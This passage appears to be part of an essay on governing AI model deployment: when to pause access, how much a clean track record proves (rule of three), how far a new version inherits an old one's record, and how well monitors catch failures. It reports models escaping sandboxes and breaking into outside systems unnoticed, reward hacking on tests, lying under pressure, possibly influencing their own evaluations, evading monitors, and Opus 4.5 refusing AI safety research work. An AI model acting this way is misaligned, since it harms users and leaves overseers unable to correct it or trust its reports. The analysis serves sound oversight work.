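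A lab can find such faults more safely through drills. Before each new access level opens, someone should stop a live session without warning the team and time the shutdown. The drill should include cancelling the agent's credentials, stopping any other agents it has started, and handing its unfinished work to the previous version or to a person. The GPT-4o case shows why the lab needs to know these times in advance. OpenAI changed the system prompt quickly, but took about 24 hours to return fully to the old version because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. That delay may be acceptable when the fault is flattery, but it would be far too long if an agent were deleting data.

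### When to pause

An approval could reasonably start by listing the following warning signs. The first five call for an immediate stop, and the others for keeping access at its current level.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The version gets past a technical barrier or reaches a system outside its approved set | Stop all its sessions at that access level |
| It hides or misreports something it did | Stop all its sessions and recheck its earlier work |
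| It causes harm that nobody can undo, such as publishing private material | Stop all sessions that have the permission involved |
| Logs are missing, a monitor is down, or reviewers fall behind on serious alerts | Stop unattended work until someone fixes the gap |
| Staff can't stop a session within the agreed time | Allow only sessions that a person watches |
| A known fault is several times as common as forecast | Hold access and read the transcripts |
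| A new kind of fault appears, even a harmless one | Hold access and build a test for it |
| Several experienced users say that something seems wrong | Hold access until the signatory answers them in writing |

Anyone on duty should be able to order a stop without calling a meeting, but a restart should need the signatory's approval. Some stops will be mistaken. If too many are, people will start dismissing alerts without reading them, so the lab should count its false alarms and improve the monitors that cause them rather than quietly raise the alert threshold for everything.

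These rules would have stopped staff use of early versions of Mythos Preview within the first weeks. This would have set back Anthropic's research somewhat, but the setback would have been reasonable because Anthropic was retraining the model anyway to remove the behaviour. The last rule would have held back the GPT-4o update during its trial.

Restoring access should take more evidence than OpenAI published for its long-running model. The lab could withhold a third of the recorded failures from the people who design the new training and safeguards, then replay each many times so that the model misbehaves often enough to test the monitor. The signatory should see the number of replays, how many times the monitor missed misbehavior, and what the model attempted each time. If the lab has retrained the model, the new version should start at a lower access level than the one the previous version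 lost, with its own tests and limits.

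## How much a track record proves, and what a new version inherits

A version that has worked for weeks without a serious failure has earned some trust, and a lab can calculate how much with a short formula. It is usually less than people expect, because a lab needs a very large number of clean sessions to show that serious failures are rare enough. The record also covers only that version, so a lab that replaces it has to decide how much the old record still counts.

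### The rule of three

Suppose a version fails in some particular way with probability *p* in each session, and that the sessions are independent of each other. The chance of *n* sessions in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long clean run would be very lucky if *p* were large, so the run is evidence that *p* is small. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

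(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* independent uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

The true failure rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, because the record can't exclude any lower rate. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. If the volume of use is constant, the rule also applies to time, so a lab needs three years without a failure to show that failures happen less than once a year.

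Suppose a lab's version 1 has completed 2 million sessions without a serious failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3 in 2 million, or 1.5 per million. Its successor, version 2, has completed only 100,000 sessions without a serious failure, so its bound is 30 per million. If staff run 350,000 sessions a week, version 2's record is compatible with up to about 10 serious failures a week, compared with about one every two weeks for version 1.

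| Days of use for version 2 | Clean sessions | Upper bound per million | Failures a week it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 30 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 500,000 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1 million | 3 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 2 million | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Version 2 needs 40 days to match version 1's track record. If the lab replaces its models every six weeks, version 2 will then have only two days before its own replacement. The table also assumes full use from the start. In a cautious trial of 500 sessions a day, version 2 would need about 11 years.

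These figures are also too favorable, because real sessions are seldom independent. If staff usually start 20 nearly identical agents on the same task, 2 million sessions may amount to only 100,000 independent trials. The bound for version 1 would then also be 30 per million.

### Aircraft, cars and gradual expansion

Engineers faced this problem before AI labs did. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can show this by testing. They also found that if an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and a system runs for some time without failure, the odds that it will run for the same time again without failure are only even. They examined other kinds of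 evidence, including experience with similar earlier products, and found that none of it was enough to show that a system met the requirement.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same throughout, whereas a lab would replace its model many times in that period.

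Later work is more encouraging about what a lab can learn if it starts with some independent reason for confidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, put the common practice of starting small and expanding gradually on a mathematical footing. In a simple case, a lab's tests make it 90% sure that a version doesn't have a certain fault at all. If the fault does exist, its rate *p* could be anything. After *n* clean sessions, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is

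[0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)^(2*n*)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)^*n*]

This is never lower than about 97%, whatever *p* is. A frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a very rare one will probably not appear in the next *n* sessions either. The minimum occurs at a fault rate between these two. If the lab is only 50% sure to begin with, the minimum falls to 83%. If it starts 90% sure, as before, but wants to run ten times as many sessions next, the minimum is 93%.

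This result supports widening access in steps, but most of the 97% confidence comes from the initial 90%, which was set before the first session. If the tests behind that 90% were poor, a short clean run does little to correct it. The result also holds only while the version and its work stay the same.

### Counting old sessions at a discount

A lab that gives version 2 no credit for version 1's track record is probably being too strict, since the two usually share most of their training methods and often much of their training. But giving full credit would ignore what changed. A compromise is to count each old session as a fraction of a new one. Statisticians call this a *power prior* and sometimes use it with data from earlier clinical trials. The bound becomes 3 divided by the sum of the new sessions and the discounted old ones.

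| Value of one old session | Equivalent clean sessions for version 2 | Upper bound per million | Failures a week it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 30 | 10.5 |
| One hundredth | 120,000 | 25 | 8.8 |
| One tenth | 300,000 | 10 | 3.5 |
| One half | 1.1 million | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Full value | 2.1 million | 1.4 | 0.5 |

If version 2 inherits one tenth of the earlier version's record, the bound falls from 30 to 10 per million, which would otherwise take four more days of clean use. But the bound depends far more on the chosen fraction than on version 2's own record so far, and the formula gives no basis for choosing it. A lab in a hurry could choose one half and have its approval the same day.

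The discount also misrepresents how models change, because it treats the old record as diluted evidence about version 2 when retraining may leave one habit almost untouched and change another a lot. Suppose there is a 90% chance that retraining left the habit being measured alone. In the other 10% of cases, the old record is worthless and the bound is still 30 per million, however many old sessions there are. The signatory most needs to know about this second case, and averaging the two hides it.

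### When the new version is supposed to be better

Labs usually expect a new version to behave better than the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that assessors can overestimate the reliability of new software if they use their beliefs about the old software as the starting point for judging tests of the new one. This can happen even when they are certain that the new software is more reliable.

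A second invented case shows why. There is a 20% chance that version 1 has a fault that appears in one session in 100, and an 80% chance that it fails only once in a million sessions. Retraining makes the fault, if it exists, a hundred times rarer, which makes it less harmful but also harder to find. Version 2 then completes 1,000 clean sessions. The chance that it has the fault is still about 18%, because a fault that now appears once in 10,000 sessions usually stays hidden for 1,000. Someone who assumed that the fault still appeared once in 100 sessions would wrongly conclude that it was almost certainly absent.

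This applies to labs that train against known bad behaviour, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. After such training, a short clean run is weaker evidence than it would have been before.

In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) studied claims of improvement that an assessor only partly believes. Such doubt lowers confidence in the new version, partly through simple arithmetic. If a lab is 95% sure that version 1 meets its safety target and 90% sure that version 2 is no worse, it can rely on only 85% confidence that version 2 meets the target, because the 5% and 10% chances of error could add up.

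### What could justify a discount

The best evidence for setting a discount would be the lab's own history of replacing models. Suppose that in 38 of 40 past replacements, the new version's rate for a given kind of failure was at most eight times the old version's. The lab could then multiply version 1's bound by eight, which gives a bound of 12 per million for version 2 before it has run any sessions. The new bound holds with about 90% confidence rather than 95%, because both the old bound and the multiplier can be wrong.

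Published figures suggest that the multiplier would have to be large. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 behaviours that OpenAI tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Recent Claude models differ more from one another. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test that put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

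That is a thirteenfold difference within one product line in five months. The improvement may not be real, since Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. A lab that had used Mythos 5's rate to forecast Mythos 5.2's would have been far too pessimistic. The next change could go the other way, and if it were as large, the same method would make the lab too optimistic by the same factor.

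A more serious limit of a track record is that a lab can compare versions only on failures common enough to count, but it most wants the old version's record to carry over for failures that neither version has ever shown. So it has to assume that rare failures change between versions about as much as common ones do, and nobody has good evidence for that.

Counting part of an old version's record toward a new one is most justified when the new version differs by a small amount of training, does the same work with the same tools, and gets similar results on tests for the failure in question. The lab should decide what fraction of the record to count for each kind of failure before it sees the new version's results, and count none of it where it has no argument for doing so. For example, a similar tone in chat doesn't justify counting the old version's record of handling passwords safely.

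### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

Anthropic's risk assessments rely partly on the same kind of inheritance, though without a numerical discount. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 explains the reasoning, which concerns "coherent misaligned goals", meaning dangerous aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations.

1. Earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, had been in very wide use, some of it in fairly high-stakes work.
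2. If any of them had been pursuing such goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs, and it saw none.
3. Its usual way of training models therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
4. Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capability that it is very unlikely to have them.

The third step makes the argument more plausible than simply adding old sessions to new ones, because a new version with no record of its own still comes from a process that has one. Anthropic's experiments also supported the argument. When its researchers deliberately tried to make misaligned models, small changes to the normal training didn't readily produce ones that were consistently or subtly misaligned. In one study, they needed heavy-handed methods to instil a hidden objective and intensive further training to stop the model from readily revealing it.

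The argument is much narrower than a general claim of safety. It doesn't rule out that a new version has become twice as likely to delete the wrong files, because that could happen without a hidden goal. Anthropic also treats the argument as only one part of its case, alongside an alignment assessment of the model itself and evidence that the model would be bad at hiding dangerous goals from that assessment.

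Anthropic acknowledged that the argument can't establish in advance that all its future models will be safe, and that someone who poisoned the training data could make a new version misaligned even if it was otherwise similar to earlier ones. A model could also deliberately avoid doing anything suspicious for many months. Anthropic thought current models were very unlikely to do this without an earlier, clumsier failure that gave warning.

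Anthropic also listed conditions under which the reasoning would stop applying. One is that a new model is trained on at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes, or has gains from pretraining (the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text) equivalent to five times as much computing power. Another is that a model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) on Claude Opus 4 had already set limits of this kind. Opus 4.1 stayed within them, so the earlier analysis could cover it, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

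Such conditions are a good idea, and other labs could copy them. Before anyone uses the model, a lab already knows how much it has scaled up training, so it can check that condition first. But the factor of five is a judgement, and even a small amount of training can change behaviour a lot.

Anthropic made the same argument in its February 2026 Risk Report, again about Opus 4.6. It gave the argument less weight in its April analysis of Mythos Preview, because the capability gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between previous releases. It thought the argument still had some force, since the parts of development most relevant to alignment had changed less.

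In the April analysis, Anthropic also wrote that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", so the assessment doesn't trivially extend even to similar later models, and that it would probably repeat the analysis for new training runs. This seems to conflict with treating similarity between versions as strong evidence. The most reasonable reading seems to be that the company's training reliably avoids consistent dangerous goals, while particular habits change from one version to the next. On that reading, a new version inherits some protection against the worst case but very little of its predecessor's record on ordinary failures, which are most of what a lab sees.

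### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's published ratings of the risk from misalignment changed as follows.

| Assessment | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
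| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic raised the rating in August because recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had left it more uncertain. It still argued that experience with earlier models made severe and widespread hidden misalignment unlikely. Taken at face value, its arguments supported a rating of "very low" for the misalignment they mainly addressed.

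The rule of three helps explain why this was reasonable. None of the incidents was a catastrophe of the kind the rating covers, so the count of those was still zero. But models had broken into real systems, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed for months. This lowered the chance that the company would have noticed other failures, which reduced the value of every clean session it had counted, for old and new models alike.

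Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating and would have chosen it even if all of Anthropic's main claims had persuaded him, because the claims might still be wrong. He also points out that Anthropic rated one component, the risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment, as "low" by itself, so the total could hardly be lower.

His main doubt is about how much of Anthropic's case depends on one claim, that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. The company acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its others fail too. The evidence is therefore less varied than the long list of claims suggests. A model with strong covert abilities could undermine the alignment tests, the monitoring and the record of earlier use at once.

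METR's reviewers also judged the risk to be low, though they questioned the Risk Report's methodology, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only the report can't check whether the record is complete, only whether the conclusion follows from it.

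In November Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Keeping it there was the better choice, even though the lower escape rate could have supported a return to "very low". The rating had gone up because of doubt about whether Anthropic would notice failures, and a better test score doesn't resolve that doubt.

### Skill raises the stakes

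A track record shows how often a model fails, but a lab also cares how bad the failures are. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview to a mountain guide to explain how it could be both the company's best-aligned model and probably its riskiest. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more dangerous places.

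According to the company, the same is true of models. A more capable model does more damage when it misbehaves, and its users give it more freedom. It also often uses methods that are less familiar to them, so they catch less through casual supervision.

Suppose version 2 fails half as often as version 1, but each failure does ten times as much damage. The expected harm is five times as high, even though the record has improved. The rule of three misses this because it only bounds how often failures happen. The signatory needs a separate estimate of the worst damage the version could do in one session at the proposed access level.

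Greater skill can also turn harmless attempts into incidents. If version 1 tried to obtain forbidden passwords once in 100,000 sessions and never succeeded, 2 million sessions would contain about 20 attempts but might contain no recorded incident. Version 2 could try just as often and succeed every time. A lab that wants to apply an old version's record to a new one should therefore count attempts, and give no credit for incidents the old version avoided only because it lacked the skill to cause them.

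Inheritance still has some value despite this objection. A more skilful model also makes fewer honest mistakes, and Anthropic says its argument from earlier models holds only if the previous model was not dramatically less capable. But a large jump in skill should reduce the credit a new model gets for old sessions, even when it does better on every test of behaviour. Anthropic reduced that credit in April, though it still rated the overall risk "very low".

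### Work the old version never did

Sessions at one access level are evidence about the tasks people do at that level. If 1% of version 1's sessions were unattended overnight runs, the lab would have 20,000 such runs without a failure. The upper bound on their failure rate would be 150 per million, a hundred times the bound for all sessions. If a promotion turned all 350,000 weekly sessions into overnight runs, the record would be compatible with up to about 52 failures a week. If version 1 had never worked overnight, its record would give no bound on the failure rate of overnight runs.

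The cars in Kalra and Paddock's study would have the same problem if they had driven only in dry weather. Engineers deal with it by testing a system in the mix of conditions it will meet in service. A lab can't easily do this before promoting a model, because staff invent much of the new work only after the new access is granted.

In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic offered some evidence that behaviour carries over between settings. The safety-relevant behaviour of its past models had not changed in major ways between internal tests, wide use by staff, ordinary customer use and high-stakes customer use. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem, and this generally showed up both before and after release. The closest to an exception was Opus 4.5, which sometimes refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic's own tests missed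 this, but the UK AI Security Institute found it before release.

This is useful evidence about the models of that period, but it became weaker soon afterwards, when Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared in long sessions that the tests hadn't reproduced. Evidence from one access level probably transfers best when the new level adds users or more of the same work. Longer runs, new tools and less supervision change the situation, so the lab should count old sessions as evidence about them only if those sessions had the same features.

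### Failures that nobody saw

The rule of three assumes that someone would notice every failure. If the chance of noticing a failure is *d*, then a clean record of *n* sessions counts as only *d* × *n* sessions, and the bound becomes 3/(*d* × *n*). With a detection rate of 50%, version 1's bound rises from 1.5 to 3 per million. At 10% it is 15 per million, and at 1% it is 150 per million.

To detect a problem, a reviewer has to look at the session, recognise the problem, and follow it up. The chance of review can depend on when the problem occurs. Anthropic reports that when its staff used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the model's code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. Each check covered everything earlier in the session. If 10% of actions are checked at random, a harmful action followed by 20 more has about an 89% chance of being reviewed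 (1 − 0.9^21), but a harmful action at the very end has only a 10% chance.

In a pilot test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks and all 37 simpler ones from the UK AI Security Institute. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 37 examples is compatible with missing about 8% of such cases. In real use, the supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Catching attacks in real use therefore depended heavily on the filter and the summaries, but Anthropic had not included the filter in its test.

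Anthropic reported in February that neither its staff nor the supervisor had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the dangers the company was assessing. An early version of the same model had already broken into outside systems in January, but staff did not discover the incident until August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The incident went unnoticed because monitoring did not cover it, so a better supervisor for staff sessions would not have helped.

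The incident doesn't refute the argument about hidden goals, because it took place in a misconfigured hacking exercise and Anthropic found no sign of a wider aim. But the argument's second step was that the company would have seen warning signs, and Mowshowitz asks "So, are you sure you would notice?" after recounting the missed incidents.

For many kinds of failure, a lab can measure its chance of noticing. Staff could secretly plant 100 realistic examples in the logs and count how many reach a person who acts on them. This works for visible harm such as leaked files, but much less well for a model that deliberately does slightly poor safety research, because the people writing the examples would have to guess what that looks like. The lab doesn't know its chance of noticing such failures, so a clean record puts no real limit on how often they happen.

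### An honest account of the old record

Suppose the signatory at the first invented lab counts each version 1 session as a tenth of a version 2 session, finds that one in five version 1 sessions involved the kind of work now proposed, and estimates from planted examples that staff would notice half of all failures. Version 1's 2 million sessions then count as 20,000 (2 million × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/2). Version 2's 100,000 sessions count as 50,000 (100,000 × 1/2) if they all involved the proposed work. Together they give an upper bound of 43 failures per million sessions, or 15 a week.

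Without the old record, the figure would be 21 failures a week instead of 15. One more day of clean use by version 2 would reduce it by more than the old record does. The result is also worse than the 10 a week in the original calculation, which gave version 1 no credit but assumed that the lab would notice every failure. Improving detection from 50% to 90% would bring the 15 failures a week down to about 8. Raising the discount from one tenth to one half would bring them down to 7, but that figure would be justified only if the lab had evidence for the larger fraction. The lab can measure detection with planted examples, and better detection would also benefit the next version.

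Fifteen failures a week may be acceptable if each is a bad edit that a colleague can reverse. If the lab can tolerate only one failure a year, it would need three years of failure-free use at full volume to demonstrate that rate, even with perfect detection, and no version will last that long. In that case, the signatory shouldn't approve the access based on a track record, old or new. The lab has to make the failure less harmful or impossible, for example by withholding permission to delete backups or publish files.

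## Re-checking each new version at a bearable cost

Little of a model version's track record applies to its successor, so most of the evidence for the new version has to come from fresh tests. Because running every test on every version would take up much of a lab's time, labs look for good reasons to run fewer.

### What a full check consumes

Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview describes this work in unusual detail. The automated audit started from about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Two investigator models each ran every scenario with the candidate, for a total of about 2,300 sessions, and a judge model scored each session on several dozen dimensions. An investigator can rewind and restart, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. Older models need the same audit for their scores to be comparable, so comparing a candidate with two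 predecessors takes about 6,900 sessions.

Anthropic had previously used a variant of an earlier model as the investigator. Mythos Preview was far better at drawing out worrying behaviour, so this time the company split the sessions between the two. Both investigators found the same overall trends. But a lab that upgrades its investigator has to test its old models again with the new one, because otherwise it can't tell whether a worse score is due to the candidate model or the change of investigator.

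The table adds figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026.

| Work | Model | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Review of behaviour during training | Mythos Preview | Several hundred thousand transcripts, summarised by another model |
| Test of writing working attacks on the Firefox browser | Mythos Preview | 250 attempts |
| Test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Opus 4.8 | 40 attempts, each with a GPU for up to 24 hours |
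| Live bounty for hijacking the model with planted instructions | Opus 4.8 | One week |

The virus-shell test alone could use 960 GPU-hours, but expert time is probably the scarcer resource. If the "many hundreds" of expert hours behind Mythos Preview's alignment assessment means 600, the assessment would take 15 people a full working week. Between 7 April and 24 July 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 with Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, about one release every three weeks. Assessing each release this way would take a third of those 15 people's time, not counting any work on internal snapshots.

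### A remark about time pressure

*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) points out that Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview, with a 232-page system card. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a near-final draft and access to internal discussions, and asked it for a review. In section 6.1.3 of the card, Mythos Preview remarked that Anthropic had assembled the alignment assessment under time pressure. According to the technology site allthings.how, the model also noted open questions about evaluation awareness and less evidence from staff use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed.

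That agreement matters more than the remark, because the model had only read what staff wrote. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic asked only whether the draft fairly summarised its internal investigations, not whether the investigations had reached the right answer. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted to know how the model would respond to deliberately unreasonable summaries. Testing this would take little effort, and a lab that wants to save expert time by using models as reviewers should do it first.

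Anthropic had described similar pressure in February. While preparing to release Claude Opus 4.6, staff used the model extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse results and fix problems quickly. A misaligned model could have used that access to influence its own results, and Anthropic warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals. That reasoning is a little circular, because some of the evidence about the model's goals came from evaluations the model may have helped to repair. Using the previous version for the repairs would largely avoid the problem.

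### Arguing from a stronger model

A lab can avoid a lot of testing by showing that a new version is no more capable than one it has already assessed. Anthropic's August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 sets out a numerical rule the company used to apply for this. A model needed a comprehensive new assessment if its test results suggested at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the earlier model, or if six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy required no more testing, but Anthropic ran automated tests anyway.

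Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8 by comparing it with Mythos Preview, a stronger model. It had already tested Mythos Preview in trials with human experts and judged it below the threshold because it couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological weapons. Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on most automated biology tests, so Anthropic concluded that it was also below the threshold and skipped the expert trials. This is sensible as long as the cheaper automated tests rank the two models in the same order as the expert trials would have.

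Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview in two results. In a test of evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic thinks its grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and it doesn't rely on this test for decisions about thresholds. If Anthropic is right about the script, as it may well be, it has no valid score for Mythos Preview on this test and can't use the test to support the claim that Opus 4.8 is weaker.

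The other exception was a test in which models predict how well RNA sequences work. Opus 4.8 ranked the whole set slightly better, with a correlation of 0.786 against 0.768, but it was much worse at ranking the best 5% of sequences (−0.029 against 0.214). Anthropic judged that the better overall score didn't indicate a material increase in risk. The best sequences probably matter more to someone designing new ones, but Anthropic first reported the top-5% measure in this same card. A lab can explain away almost any exception if it chooses the measure after seeing the scores, so it should write down in advance which results would rule out relying on the comparison.

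A single scale of capability is also too simple. Different snapshots of Opus 4.6 were strongest in different areas, such as biology or cybersecurity, so Anthropic based its assessment on the highest score any snapshot achieved in each area. This precaution takes little extra work, and other labs could use it whenever they compare versions.

Even a correct comparison of skill doesn't account for where people will use the model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, but it released Opus 4.8 to everyone. It therefore also had to consider the risks that the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments.

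The comparison doesn't cover behaviour either. Opus 4.8 was somewhat worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting *prompt injection*, in which instructions planted in a web page or file hijack an agent, although Anthropic's added safeguards closed the gap in practice. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7 described it as more honest than Opus 4.6 but more inclined to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. Nobody could have predicted these changes from a capability score. Anthropic did run a broad alignment assessment of Opus 4.8, and reduced only its testing of dangerous skills, where the argument from a stronger model works best.

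In July, Anthropic similarly argued that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning if Anthropic has confirmed that Opus 5's half price and somewhat higher speed don't change the conclusion. These differences could change it for unattended work. If the same budget pays for twice as many agents, and each misbehaves as often as before, the lab will have twice as many incidents.

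### Tests that every version passes

Comparisons between models depend on good tests, but many tests have become *saturated*, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them. For example, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the hacking challenges in Cybench when it had up to 30 attempts at each, and Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic had already written in February that its existing cybersecurity benchmarks could no longer track progress.

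Harder tests take work to build and maintain. In the Firefox test, nearly all of Mythos Preview's successful attacks relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from. Anthropic had to create a second version of the test without those flaws to learn what else the model could do.

Labs sometimes replace a saturated test with people's judgement. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits of Anthropic's benchmarks for automated AI research, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that, with current or near-future tools, the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Some thought it might with sufficiently powerful supporting software. One experimental set-up had more than doubled the model's score on an automated test.

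Mowshowitz complained in July that the autonomy tests were still fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". A survey is more informative than a test that every model passes, but it is a poor way to compare versions. Employees' expectations rise as they get used to better models, so the same answer in February and July may mean different things.

Saturation is less of a problem in tests of whether a model behaves harmlessly, because a perfect score is the aim. On the harder set of harmful requests used to test Opus 4.7, every recent model scored above 99%. Mowshowitz would keep such tests as sanity checks and hold back a model that gave an interesting result. This seems right, because automated tests are easy to repeat and a fall from 99% to 90% would be alarming.

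### One assessment for several models

Labs also save effort by assessing similar models together. In June, Anthropic published one system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in places applied Mythos 5's results to Fable 5 "by extension". It seems safe to test the less protected model and assume the one with more safeguards will do at least as well.

A model that tests well without safeguards may do worse with them. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 4.7 resisted prompt injection very well in computer-use tests but did worse once Anthropic added its safeguards, and that Anthropic had no explanation. Good results can also depend on safeguards that other products lack. Anthropic largely dealt with some child-safety weaknesses in the June models by changing the Claude.ai system prompt, which doesn't help products that run the same models with a different prompt.

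Grouping also leaves less evidence about each version. If a lab divides 2,300 audit sessions among five versions, each gets 460. With no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.65% on each version's failure rate, compared with 0.13% if one version had all the sessions. The lab can use the lower figure for the group only if it has grounds to believe that the versions fail at the same rate, and it usually runs the tests to find out whether they do.

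A cautious lab would generalize more readily from bad results than from good ones. Anthropic's joint card for its September models reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often stated things it knew to be false when system prompts instructed it to. A lab should assume that such a fault affects every model in the group until a test shows otherwise. It should extend a good result only to models with the same weights, and still run a short test of each configuration.

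### Approving kinds of change in advance

Regulators of medical software also deal with frequent updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for an AI-enabled device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test and introduce each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, as long as it follows the plan.

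An AI lab could do something similar for routine changes, but changes with the same label can have very different effects. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) tested eleven kinds of update on small classification models. Compressing a model by storing its weights at lower precision, a common way to make it cheaper to run, typically left accuracy unchanged. Another compression method, which an engineer might also assume was safe, typically reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points. A rule that approved "compression" in advance would have allowed both.

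So a plan has to include a test that each change must pass, as the FDA's does. It also has to cover combinations of changes, because approving each change in the GPT-4o update separately would not have prevented its sycophancy. A lab could reasonably start with the following division.

| Change | Approve in advance? | Check each time |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights at lower precision | Yes | Old and new make the same choices in nearly all of a fixed set of cases |
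| New wording in the system prompt, with the same permissions | Yes | Short automated audit |
| Stricter safety classifier | Yes | Attack tests with the classifier on and off |
| Further training on familiar kinds of task | Only for work that staff can easily reverse | Automated audit and a comparison with the old version |
| New reward or training environment | No | Full alignment assessment |
| New tool or wider permissions | No | Review as a promotion |

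Such a plan also needs a limit on how many changes it can cover. Balachandran cites work by Jean Feng and colleagues on "bio-creep" in medical software updates, a gradual loss of quality over a series of approvals that each allow a small decline. If each update may lose up to one percentage point, ten correctly approved updates could lose ten points in total. To prevent this, the lab should compare every candidate with the last fully checked version as well as the version it replaces.

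### Grading only the disagreements

Much of the work in comparing two versions is having people decide which answers are right. Balachandran's method reduces this work by running the old and new versions on the same cases and setting aside those where they give the same answer. These cases can't make one version more accurate than the other, because both versions are either right or wrong.

Let *D* be the new version's error minus the old version's error on a case. If answers are simply right or wrong, *D* is 1 when only the new version is wrong, −1 when only the old one is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let *A* be 1 if the versions disagree and 0 if they agree. The average loss of accuracy, Δ, is then

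Δ = E[*D*] = E[*D* × *A*]

where E means the average over all cases. It follows that Δ can't be larger than ρ, the share of cases on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 0.3% of cases, the new version can't be more than 0.3 percentage points less accurate.

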